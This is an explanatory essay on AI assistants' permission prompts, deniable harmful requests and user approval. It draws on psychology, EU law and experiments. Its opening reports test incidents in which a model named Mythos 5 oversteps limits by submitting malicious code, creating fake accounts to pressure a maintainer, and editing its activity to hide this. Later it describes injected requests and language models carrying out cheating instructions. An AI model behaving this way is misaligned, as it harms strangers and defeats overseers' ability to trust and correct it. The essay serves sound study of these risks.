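In a more serious example, from a test in July 2026, a model kept pressing a person for approval. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a cybersecurity exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. A maintainer decides which proposed changes become part of a project, so the model needed the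 maintainer's approval much as an assistant needs its user's.

The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that when someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It had also left accounts, materials and instructions for other agents working on the exercise, and some of those agents found and used them. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

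The fake accounts hide the repetition. A maintainer who gets five messages from one stranger about the same change will probably become suspicious, but five messages from what seem to be five people look like evidence that other users want the change, and they may make the maintainer feel unreasonable for holding out. Editing the earlier activity has a similar effect, since it removes what the maintainer would need to see a pattern. Both are ways to stop q in the formula from falling as n rises.

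The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the model to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, although it behaved this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, and most of those actions belonged to a single sustained effort. The person the model pressured was also a stranger, not its user. The incident therefore doesn't show how often an assistant would pressure its own user this way.

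A follow-up experiment came closer to testing whether a model accepts a "no". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the moment just before the model submitted its malicious code. They edited the summary that the model keeps of its work during long tasks, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise.

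Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. It carried on in three of 25 samples, though with so few samples the underlying failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. They also acknowledge that such a limit would usually appear in the user's or developer's instructions, where a model might give it more weight. Anthropic similarly found in its own review that it was "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

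Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. A newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, produced no attacks. That may be a real improvement, but Järviniemi and colleagues think it is partly because Opus 5.5 was more aware that someone might be testing it.

These results are a reason not to rely on the model to retain and follow a user's refusal. If the software enforces the refusal, the action won't run, whatever the model outputs. But the model can still propose another action, and the user has to be ready to refuse again.

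### The law on asking again

European Union law recognises repeated asking as a form of manipulation but restricts it only in some cases. The main provision is Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. It forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Paragraph 3 mentions asking users to make a choice they have already made, but only as a practice on which the European Commission "may issue guidelines" about how the ban applies. Recital 67, in the Act's preamble, includes repeated requests among the manipulative practices the ban should cover, but a recital helps courts interpret a law and doesn't create a duty by itself.

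Article 25 is also narrow. It applies to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and an assistant that privately handles one person's email probably isn't one. Paragraph 2 excludes any practice that falls under the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, or its directive on unfair commercial practices. This removes many of the most familiar cases, because the GDPR covers websites that keep asking for consent to use personal data, and the directive may cover apps that keep pushing a subscription. *Digital Regulation*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, also points out this exclusion. Even where the ban applies, platforms don't always obey it. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found that they were still using manipulative designs.

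The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would deal with repeated asking more directly, though only for cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise and track visitors. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* describes an earlier compromise text that would have made sites wait at least six months after a refusal before asking again for the same purpose. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that EU member states agreed on a four-month wait on October 21, 2026. According to netzpolitik.org's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Germany thought three months was enough and wanted exceptions that would let sites ask sooner.

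A waiting period works by limiting how many times a site can ask. Suppose a visitor gives in to one cookie request in five. A site that can ask every four months makes three requests a year and has a 49% chance of getting consent. With a six-month wait, it makes two requests and has a 36% chance. A site that asks on every daily visit is almost certain to get consent within the year.

Rijo reports that the member states' text also removes a stronger measure, an article that would have made websites obey a signal from the visitor's browser. The Commission had wanted visitors to be able to refuse once for all sites instead of separately on each one. None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament has to agree on its own position before the two sides can negotiate, and netzpolitik.org expects that to happen in February 2027.

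The Commission's proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, published on November 11, 2026, covers more kinds of asking. The proposal would let consumers turn off features that encourage excessive or compulsive spending, including "persistent prompts", according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* reports that it would also replace the unfair practices directive and add specific rules on manipulative interfaces.

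The proposal includes rights for people who use an AI agent to buy things. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, say it still needs careful study to establish whether it would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved. A right to turn off spending prompts would do little for a user whose assistant keeps asking to send her documents to a stranger, because the company that makes the assistant may not want to pressure her and the thief who planted the request won't follow consumer law.

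## Harmful requests with an innocent explanation

Repeated requests make refusing tiresome, but a request with a good explanation can succeed the first time, even when the user is rested and reads it carefully. If the user refuses anyway, the explanation still protects whoever is behind the request, because the user can't show that anyone meant harm. Linguists and philosophers have studied this protection mostly in conversation, where people use hints to offer bribes and make threats.

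### Why people hint

*The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) analyses the choices of a driver stopped by a police officer for running a red light. The driver would rather pay a $50 bribe than get a ticket, but he doesn't know whether the officer is corrupt. If he offers the money openly, a corrupt officer will let him go and an honest one will arrest him. If he says nothing, he gets the ticket either way. He could also say that maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here. A corrupt officer will understand and take the money. An honest officer will understand too but couldn't prove attempted bribery in court, so the driver just gets the ticket.

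Let h be the share of officers who are honest, and let B, T and A be what a bribe, a ticket and an arrest cost the driver. His average costs are then

silence: T

open offer: h × A + (1 − h) × B

hint: h × T + (1 − h) × B

Suppose a bribe costs a driver $50, a ticket $200 and an arrest $5,000, and four in five officers are honest. On average, saying nothing costs the driver $200, openly offering a bribe costs $4,010, and hinting at one costs $170. As long as a bribe costs less than a ticket and a ticket costs less than an arrest, hinting is the best choice whenever some officers are honest and others are corrupt.

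This depends on an honest officer needing clearer words to make an arrest than a corrupt one needs to take the money. In a simpler version of the model, both kinds of officer become steadily more likely to act as the driver's words become more direct, and hinting is never the driver's best choice. Pinker and colleagues think honest officers are more hesitant because innocent drivers sometimes make the same remarks and a false arrest can have serious consequences.

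A thief who wants a user's documents also risks little if an innocently worded request fails. Unlike a briber, who needs the corrupt officer to see through the wording, the thief needs the user to believe it. If a careful user were told in a prompt that a stranger wanted her passport scan, she would refuse, and she would probably also look for the email or add-on behind the request. If she is told that the hotel needs the scan, she may still refuse, but she is likely to conclude that the assistant got confused. The add-on then stays installed, and the thief can try something else next week.

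### Suspicion is enough to refuse

An honest officer may be almost certain that a driver's hint is a bribe. Lee and Pinker showed people a similar conversation in *Rationales for Indirect Speech* (2010), and most put the probability of a bribe at 99%, as Peet notes in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability* (2024). So it isn't obvious what the driver gains by being vague.

The philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou (2023) answer this by asking what would happen if the speaker denied it. On their first definition, a speaker has deniability about having meant something if her audience doesn't know that she meant it once she denies it. On their more general definition, she has deniability if, after the denial, the audience can't reasonably treat the claim that she meant it as grounds for certain actions or emotions, such as making a complaint or feeling resentment. Berstler's *Non-Epistemic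 Deniability* explains that this definition is about what the audience can no longer do. The denial doesn't have to be convincing, because a listener can find it implausible and still not know that it is false.

Peet objects that the denial gives the officer no new evidence, because guilty and innocent drivers would both deny offering a bribe, and the officer knows this in advance. In Peet's view, the officer never knew that it was a bribe, however likely it seemed. Peet compares this to a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 spectators bought tickets. Any given spectator is 99% likely to be a gatecrasher, but most people think it would be wrong to convict someone on that basis.

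Peet argues that a strong suspicion can justify caution without justifying blame. If statistics suggested that your neighbour was a serial killer, you couldn't fairly hold him responsible for murder, but you could decline to let him babysit. Similarly, a user facing a permission prompt doesn't need to prove that a request is malicious before she denies it. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that her bank statements would go to a thief, at a cost of $5,000. Approving would cost her $250 on average, while phoning the hotel would take five minutes. She has a good reason to refuse, though nowhere near enough evidence to accuse anyone. A deniable request works best on someone who confuses the standard for refusing with the standard for accusing, and approves because she can't say exactly what is wrong.

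Social pressure can make this mistake more likely. Berstler argues that politeness or discretion sometimes keeps people from acting on what everyone knows, as when a family plays along with an alcoholic uncle's excuses. Dinges and Zakkou don't count this as deniability, and Peet suspects that the dispute is only about words. A user can refuse a request from software without embarrassing anybody, but the request may name a person. An employee who won't send a file that "the finance director needs today" may have to explain herself to the finance director.

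### What makes a permission request deniable

These accounts suggest that a harmful permission request is deniable if it has an innocent reading, the evidence doesn't rule that reading out, and accusing the requester would have a downside for the user. The request to forward the folder of private documents meets all three conditions. Hotels do ask for identification. The prompt may show the recipient's address, but the user probably doesn't know the hotel's address. If she treats the request as an attack, she has to interrupt the booking, search her email for the source and perhaps remove an add-on she likes. That effort would be wasted if the assistant had only misread a message from the hotel.

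The explanation gives her a reason to approve. A request to send four files to someone, with no explanation, doesn't suggest that refusing would harm her, but once she is told the hotel needs them, refusing seems to put her room at risk.

An innocent explanation also removes the oddness that would have justified a refusal. Bank statements have no obvious place in a hotel booking, so an unexplained request to send them should worry the user. Suppose she would give such a request a one-in-five chance of being harmful. If the prompt adds that the hotel needs the statements to confirm the booking, the request makes sense and she may stop worrying. But a thief can supply that explanation as easily as an honest assistant can. If both would give it equally often, it isn't evidence either way, and the chance of harm is still one in five. Even if honest assistants gave it twice as often, the chance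 would fall only to one in nine.

If she discovers weeks later where the documents went, the explanation makes the loss look like an error. An error is believable because assistants often make mistakes or overreach when no attacker is involved.

Making AI assistants more reliable would also make attacks on them harder to pass off as accidents. Suppose a company's assistants misdirect 1,000 emails in a year, 20 of them because of attacks. An investigator who called every case an accident would be right 98% of the time but would miss every attack. If better assistants cut the accidents from 980 to 20 and the number of attacks stayed the same, half of the remaining cases would be attacks, and the investigator could no longer justify closing a case because it was probably an accident.

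### Does any reason make people comply?

People often cite a photocopier experiment as evidence that almost any reason, even an empty one, is enough to get a request granted. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes how two experimenters approached 120 people about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York and asked to go first. They gave some people no reason, others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

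| Reason given | Agreed to small favour | Agreed to large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Empty | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| Real | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for the small favour. For the large favour, the empty reason made no difference, and the benefit of the real reason was not quite statistically significant. Langer and colleagues concluded that people follow a script of agreeing to favours that come with a reason, until a favour takes enough effort to make them think.

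In the famous half of this result, only five more people agreed when given an empty reason than when given none. One of the experimenters also knew what the study was meant to find. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) used the same set-up in three studies and did not reproduce the original pattern. People complied less when the experimenter gave a selfish reason, such as not wanting to wait, than when the reason was feeling ill. That is hard to explain if they were responding only to the word "because". The original remains influential, however. A 2024 post on a statistics blog, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, found 1,514 citations of it, including unsceptical ones in applied journals.

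Phone permission requests are more like an assistant's requests. Tan and colleagues (2014) studied the short explanations that developers can add when an iPhone app asks for something such as the user's contacts. According to Xu's course slides on the study, *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, 568 people looked at screenshots of requests and approved 74% of those with an explanation and 66% of those without. Participants also saw a request from an invented app, Party Planner, with one of 14 explanations. They rated some explanations more highly than others, but the wording had no significant effect on whether they approved the request.

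This result doesn't justify Xu's conclusion that people usually don't care about or understand what the explanation says. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, only about 40 people saw each explanation, so a difference between two wordings would have had to be roughly 20 percentage points to stand out from chance.

Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, tested how explanations and timing affect whether people grant app permissions. They built interactive imitations of 30 Android apps and gave 473 people a goal in each of four apps, such as backing up a vehicle's data. Each app asked for a permission either as soon as it opened or when the participant reached the feature that needed it, with or without an explanation. Across 1,824 requests, people granted about 74% of those made when the app opened without an explanation, and 92% of those made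 at the relevant feature with one.

Giving an explanation mattered more than asking in context, multiplying the odds of approval by 2.73 rather than 1.48. From a baseline of 74%, approval would rise to about 89% with an explanation alone and about 81% with asking in context alone. The false hotel request would have both advantages, since it comes with an explanation and arrives while the assistant is arranging the hotel.

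Explanations also made people feel better informed, but when Elbitar and colleagues asked them what the explanation had said, only 49% of the answers were correct and another 45% were unrelated to it. This could mean that many people responded to the presence of an explanation without taking in its content, though some may have understood it and forgotten it a minute later. The effect on approvals was similar among participants who had recalled at least one explanation, so inattention can't fully explain it. Also, 37% of participants thought the phone's operating system had written the explanation, which actually came from the app's developer, and a malicious developer would benefit from that confusion.

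In both phone studies, participants risked none of their own data by approving, and Elbitar and colleagues wrote informative explanations that matched what each app did. Approving more requests after reading a true explanation is sensible. Neither study tested a false explanation for a harmful request, so they don't show how often a deniable request would succeed. People also approve many requests without a good reason. In an experiment in *Approximate vs Precise* (Berke and Johnson, 2026), most participants let even a wallpaper app see their location.

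So "almost any reason" is too strong. Explanations do raise approval, but the evidence that empty ones work is weak, and in the photocopier study an empty one had no effect when the favour was large. This is little reassurance about harmful permissions, because they don't look like large favours. People at the photocopier could see how many pages the experimenter was holding, but clicking "allow" takes the same effort whether the assistant is sending an arrival time or a passport scan. The user will think harder about the larger request only if she notices that it is larger.

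### Small approvals that lead to larger ones

Splitting a request into steps can hide its size. An assistant might ask to send the "hotel" the user's arrival time, then her full name and date of birth, then her passport scan, and finally the rest of the folder. She would probably have refused to send all of this at once. But each request is only slightly bigger than the one before, and by the last one she has already approved the same recipient three times.

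The classic evidence for this kind of escalation comes from Freedman and Fraser (1966), who asked California householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawns. When this was the first request, 17% agreed. Agreement was 76% among people whom a different experimenter had asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving, and about 47% among those who had first been asked to sign a petition on an unrelated subject. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as someone who does such things, so the larger favour seems consistent with who they are.

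Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and it is usually much weaker than in the lawn-sign experiment. Beaman and colleagues (1983) combined the results of later experiments and found a small average effect, with nearly half of the studies showing no effect or the opposite one. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) also found a small effect. The effect may even reverse when requests come close together. In an experiment by Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), people were less likely than a control group to agree to a second request if the same person made it immediately after the first. An assistant that asks for one permission after another makes its requests in much the same way, so a user's wish to be consistent probably isn't the main danger.

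Escalation can also be a way to test what someone will accept. Pinker and colleagues describe a driver who makes increasingly direct remarks to a police officer, from an apology to an offer to settle the matter on the spot, and watches how the officer reacts. Each remark is deniable, and the driver can stop as soon as the officer looks unfriendly. An attacker could use a series of permission requests to test a user in the same way, at least if they can find out which ones she approves.

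Software can also turn a small approval into a large one without relying on the user's psychology. If she clicks "always" when the assistant asks to send her arrival time, the software may create a rule that also lets the assistant send the passport scan without asking her.

### One request in two wordings

The same request to forward the folder could appear in either of these forms:

- "Complete the identity check for your hotel booking?"
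- "Send your passport scan, tenancy contract and two bank statements to an address you have never written to?"

The first wording gives only the purpose of the request. The user can confirm that she has a hotel booking and that hotels ask for identification, but both would also be true if a thief had written the request, so checking them doesn't help her tell whether it is harmful. This wording brings d, the chance of noticing harm, close to zero in the formula for whether reading is worthwhile. With one harmful request in 500 and a $200 loss, cutting d from 80% to 5% reduces the value of reading from 32 cents to 2 cents.

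The second wording describes the effect, which she can check against facts the requester doesn't control. She can look up the hotel's address on her original booking confirmation, or phone the hotel and ask what it needs. She can also see that the request includes bank statements and that she has never written to this recipient before.

Warning a user that a message will go to an address she has never written to would sometimes be a false alarm, because the address may belong to a hotel she has just booked. An attacker who can influence the text of a prompt may also be able to make the action's effect sound harmless.

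The purpose of a request is still worth showing as long as its effect appears beside it, because the user can then check whether the two match. For example, a hotel might need to see the user's passport, but it has no obvious use for her tenancy contract.

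## How an approval gives the user and the company someone else to blame

The user and the company that made the assistant can use the false hotel request as an excuse, just as the thief who wrote it can. If the files contain other people's private details, the user can say that the assistant asked and she only clicked. The company can answer that she approved the action, and show a log entry to prove it. Both may be telling the truth, but if each can blame the other, each has less reason to prevent the next harmful request.

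### Choosing not to look

Suppose an employee's AI assistant asks for permission to send a spreadsheet to a supplier "so they can prepare the quote". The prompt links to the file's contents. If she opens the link and finds customers' home addresses, she has to either spend half an hour removing them or knowingly send them. If she doesn't open it, the quote arrives on time and she can later say truthfully that she didn't know the addresses were there.

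Herley's users ignored advice because following it took more effort than it saved, but this employee might not want to look even if looking took no effort. Researchers call this willful ignorance, which means deliberately avoiding morally relevant information.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) studied plausible deniability in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* by having people choose between two payments, A and B. The choice also determined what another participant received, based on one of two sets of payments that had been selected at random beforehand.

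| Choice | Chooser gets | Other person gets, if interests conflict | Other person gets, if interests align |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

When people knew that their interests conflicted with another person's, 74% took $5 instead of $6 so that the other person would get $5. A second group didn't know which set of payments applied, but could find out for free by clicking a button. In that group, 44% chose without finding out. When interests did conflict, only 37% of the group gave up the dollar. Three-quarters of those who had clicked did so, while everyone who hadn't clicked took the $6.

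Someone who cares only about money has no reason to click the button, so the 44% doesn't prove that people were avoiding the information. The fall in fair choices is better evidence. Only about a quarter of people took the $6 when they had to know what it would do, so some of those who took it without looking would probably have chosen fairly if they had known.

Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment with the same main title, considered more innocent explanations for not looking. Clicking a button takes a little effort and time, and people tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than a harmful failure to act. So Larson and Capra made people open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the other person's payments. Not looking then took as much effort as looking, and the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what. The share of fair choices still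 fell from 78% to 22%, though only 27 people made a choice across all versions of the experiment.

The typical drop in altruistic behaviour is smaller than the 37 percentage points in the original experiment. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. In these experiments, 40% of people avoided information they could easily have obtained, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower than when people received the information automatically.

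The share of people who avoid looking also depends heavily on the situation. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports rates from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. More people stayed ignorant under time pressure, and far fewer did when the information appeared by default. Permission prompts often reach people who are busy, and a prompt that keeps the file's contents behind a link leaves them ignorant unless they click.

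Grossman and Hua also warn that not all ignorance is deliberate, because some people are inattentive or don't think ahead. The employee with the spreadsheet might therefore have approved because she was tired of prompts, judged this one not worth reading, or preferred not to know, and the log entry would be the same in each case. The excuse may also persuade other people, since Grossman and Hua cite research by Bartling, Engl and Weber showing that ignorance can still protect people from blame.

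### Vague instructions and cheating

Users can also avoid knowing by giving vague instructions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. Honest reports would have earned them 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes, 60 cents.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a simple program do it, which they instructed in one of three ways. One group wrote a rule for each number, such as reporting a two whenever the die showed a two. Another group chose whether the program would learn from example reports that were honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes. The third group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

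| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing rules | About 75% |
| By choosing examples | About 50% |
| By setting the dial | About 15% |

These rates come from an experiment with 597 people. In a second experiment with 801 people, about 600 could choose whether to use the program. About half of them used it, and they were about as honest as the people who had to use it in the first experiment.

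Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest or being seen that way by others. A person who cheats by writing rules has to write down the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a two. A person who turns the dial towards profit never has to say how the program should make that profit.

The 15% partly reflects how the researchers counted. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and somebody could have picked a middle one without thinking of it as cheating. However, the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead. The explanation is less certain, because they found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions. They also hadn't expected honesty to fall by 20 points among the people who wrote explicit rules, and vagueness can't easily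 explain that drop.

People instruct AI assistants in ordinary language, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as a dial. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die game in their own words, they said about 25% of their instructions asked for cheating. That is close to the rate among the rule-writers, although outside raters judged that 40% of the instructions asked for cheating. So ordinary language doesn't by itself produce as much cheating as the dial did.

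People also didn't ask machines for much more cheating than they asked of other people. In a further experiment, participants owed a 35% tax on their earnings and told an agent how much income to declare. The tax went to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%. But human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat fully, while language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die game. The models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often.

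A permission prompt could make a vague instruction explicit. Suppose a user tells her assistant to get the largest possible insurance payout, and it drafts a claim for a camera she never owned. She can approve a prompt that reads "Submit the claim?" without ever having asked for a lie, but if it reads "Tell the insurer that you lost a $900 camera?", she has to approve the lie itself. Köbis and colleagues didn't test permission prompts, but they advise against interfaces that make it easier for people to say they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. Some users might prefer the vaguer prompt because it gives them that excuse, and a company that followed its users' preferences could end up providing it.

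### When the user is the one at risk

In all of these experiments, the cost of a selfish choice fell on another participant, the researchers or the Red Cross rather than on the person choosing. The results are therefore most relevant to permissions that put an employer, customers or contacts at risk.

These experiments are much less informative about a user who is about to send a stranger her own passport scan. An excuse is of little use to her, because she will suffer the loss whoever is to blame. She might still avoid looking because she dreads bad news, but the experiments didn't measure that. Some permissions put other people at risk as well as the user. The tenancy contract in her folder, for instance, probably contains her landlord's details.

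The stakes were also tiny, at most a few dollars. An employee who could lose her job over a leak has a stronger reason to look, but also more use for an excuse if she doesn't.

### Why blame falls on the person who clicked

A company can also benefit from an approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator for an accident even when that person had limited control over the automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish writes that this can happen whether or not anyone intends it.

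One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, in which part of a reactor core melted. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which was misleading because it stayed full. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

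Elish also discusses a proposal that closely resembles a permission prompt. In 2015 Tesla suggested that before a car driving itself changed lanes, the driver should "sign off" on the move by clicking the turn signal. The driver would remain responsible for a manoeuvre the car had chosen.

A user who sees a request to forward four files can't see everything the model read before making the request, and she doesn't know how often the model makes mistakes. The company can find this out much more easily, because it can test the model and study many users' sessions. If the company's log records only that she clicked "allow", anyone who reads it later won't know whether the prompt showed the file names, how long the prompt was on her screen, or how many others she had already answered that day.

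Operators don't always get the blame. Elish contrasts these cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. A technician's rapid typing set off the fault, but the press and the lawsuits blamed the machine and its manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the software. The technician could also learn of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. This suggests that people are blamed more readily when they seem to have had a chance to prevent the accident. A permission prompt gives the user such a chance, or at least appears to.

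A handful of well-known accidents can't show how common moral crumple zones are. Elish writes about how the press and the public assign blame, not about legal liability. A log entry might protect a company's reputation but not win it a lawsuit.

### What a record of consent is good for

Companies have legitimate reasons to log approvals. If an assistant makes a payment that the user never authorised, the log can support her complaint. After a theft, it can help investigators work out which files went where and when.

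A record can also protect someone who never used the assistant. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Under its preamble, systems intended to make intimate images should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. Without a record, that person would find it harder to disprove a false claim that they had agreed.

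Some users do know what they are approving. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment, a quarter of the people who looked and found that their interests conflicted with the other person's still took the extra dollar. In Larson and Capra's version 60% did, though the reported percentages suggest that this was three people out of five. An employee who opens the spreadsheet, sees the home addresses and sends it anyway can't fairly complain when the log shows her approval. Köbis and colleagues write that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which could discourage people from hinting at something they wouldn't openly request.

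Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine can't answer to society as a person can, but objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and not the designer's. An approval is good evidence against a user if the prompt told her what would happen and she had time to read it, but much weaker evidence if she saw only a request to complete an identity check.

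### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring human oversight of AI systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Such a system must be supplied to the organisation using it in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its capacities and limitations and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. Both requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

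Neither duty is in force yet. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. The new dates are:

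- December 2, 2027, for systems intended for certain sensitive uses, including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services
- August 2, 2028, for systems that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

An assistant that only answers one person's email and books her hotels will probably fall outside both groups of high-risk systems. Its work isn't among the sensitive uses, and under the European Union's amending regulation, a system intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience has no safety function. An assistant sold to employers for screening job applicants is much more likely to count as high-risk. Article 14 could therefore help a recruiter whose assistant asks her to approve rejections, but not a traveller whose assistant asks to forward her bank statements.

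Even where it applies, the duty may not achieve much. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the duty will be difficult to enforce and that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A recruiter may know that she tends to approve things without checking and still do it, because habituation doesn't depend on a conscious decision. The warning could even make her position worse after a mistake, since the company could say it had told her about the risk.

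## Why a request from one's own assistant is trusted

If a stranger emailed a user booking a hotel to ask for her bank statements, she would probably want to know who they were and why they needed them. When her assistant asks to send the same statements to the same stranger, the request comes from a helper she chose and concerns a task she gave it. She wants the booking finished, and approving looks like the last step, so she thinks about whether the task is done instead of whether sending the statements is safe.

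Some of this extra trust is reasonable. If one in five strangers who ask a user for bank statements is a thief, but only one in 500 of her assistant's requests is harmful, she should be less wary of the assistant. But the assistant's good record comes from tasks such as filing receipts and changing flights, so that record is weak evidence of what it will do after reading a thief's email.

*Are You Sure?* (Li et al., 2026), an experiment with people whose assistants had turned against them, contrasts this situation with phishing. People who have learned about phishing are suspicious of unexpected messages, but people who delegate a task expect to cooperate. The paper argues that simply telling them to be careful is therefore ineffective.

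### Automation bias can appear at the first prompt

Automation bias, or checking a system's output too little, leads to two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, and a commission error when they follow its bad advice, as a user would by approving the false hotel request.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. They also reviewed research on complacency, in which people monitor a machine poorly because other tasks compete for their attention. An assistant encourages complacency, because the point of having one is to do something else while it works.

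Most of that research predates language models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, finds evidence of automation bias with AI too, including in medical diagnosis. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Some people miss the signs of an error, while others see them but assume the system is right.

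Unlike habituation, automation bias doesn't require repetition. Someone who installed an assistant this morning hasn't had time to get used to its prompts, but she may approve the first one because she assumes the assistant knows what hotels require. The two also call for different remedies. Repeatedly changing the appearance of warnings slowed the decline among the students with their phones, but a new layout wouldn't give this user any reason to doubt her assistant's judgment.

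### An experiment with compromised assistants

Li and colleagues recruited 303 people online. Most were under 35 and had a university degree, and 39% were IT or technical professionals. In a session of about 40 minutes, each person completed three tasks with the help of AI assistants. There were nine tasks in all:

- writing cover letters
- choosing a job candidate
- writing a medical report
- assessing a programmer's code
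- answering a question from web searches
- finding a software package
- booking appointments and travel
- replying to email
- comparing transport options.

In every task, the researchers had set up the assistant to produce something harmful or misleading. For example, the booking assistant included private health information in a flight booking that didn't require it.

Each participant saw one of three warnings and was afterwards asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the assistant's output. Both "yes" and "unsure" counted as noticing.

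| Warning | When it appeared | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| Static notice | Once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | Beside every response | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | When output was suspicious, until the participant acknowledged it | 25.0% |

On a stricter measure, 2.7% of participants with the static notice could correctly describe how the attack worked, compared with 17.2% with the interrupting alert. The alerts seem to have done more than make people vaguely uneasy, since about two-thirds of those who noticed something with the alert could explain it, compared with about a third with the notice.

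Li and colleagues describe these figures as percentages of participants, but the numbers fit only if they are percentages of tasks. For example, no whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, but if each person did three tasks, 47 of the 549 tasks does. The result looks somewhat better when counted by person, because 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, noticed something in at least one of their three tasks.

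The static notice did little to warn people, since only 24% noticed it. The result for the alert is more troubling, because participants had to acknowledge it before they could continue, yet in three-quarters of the tasks they later reported nothing unusual.

Repetition can't explain much of this, because nobody did more than three tasks. Automation bias is a better explanation, but some of the manipulations were also subtle enough that a person who checked carefully could miss them.

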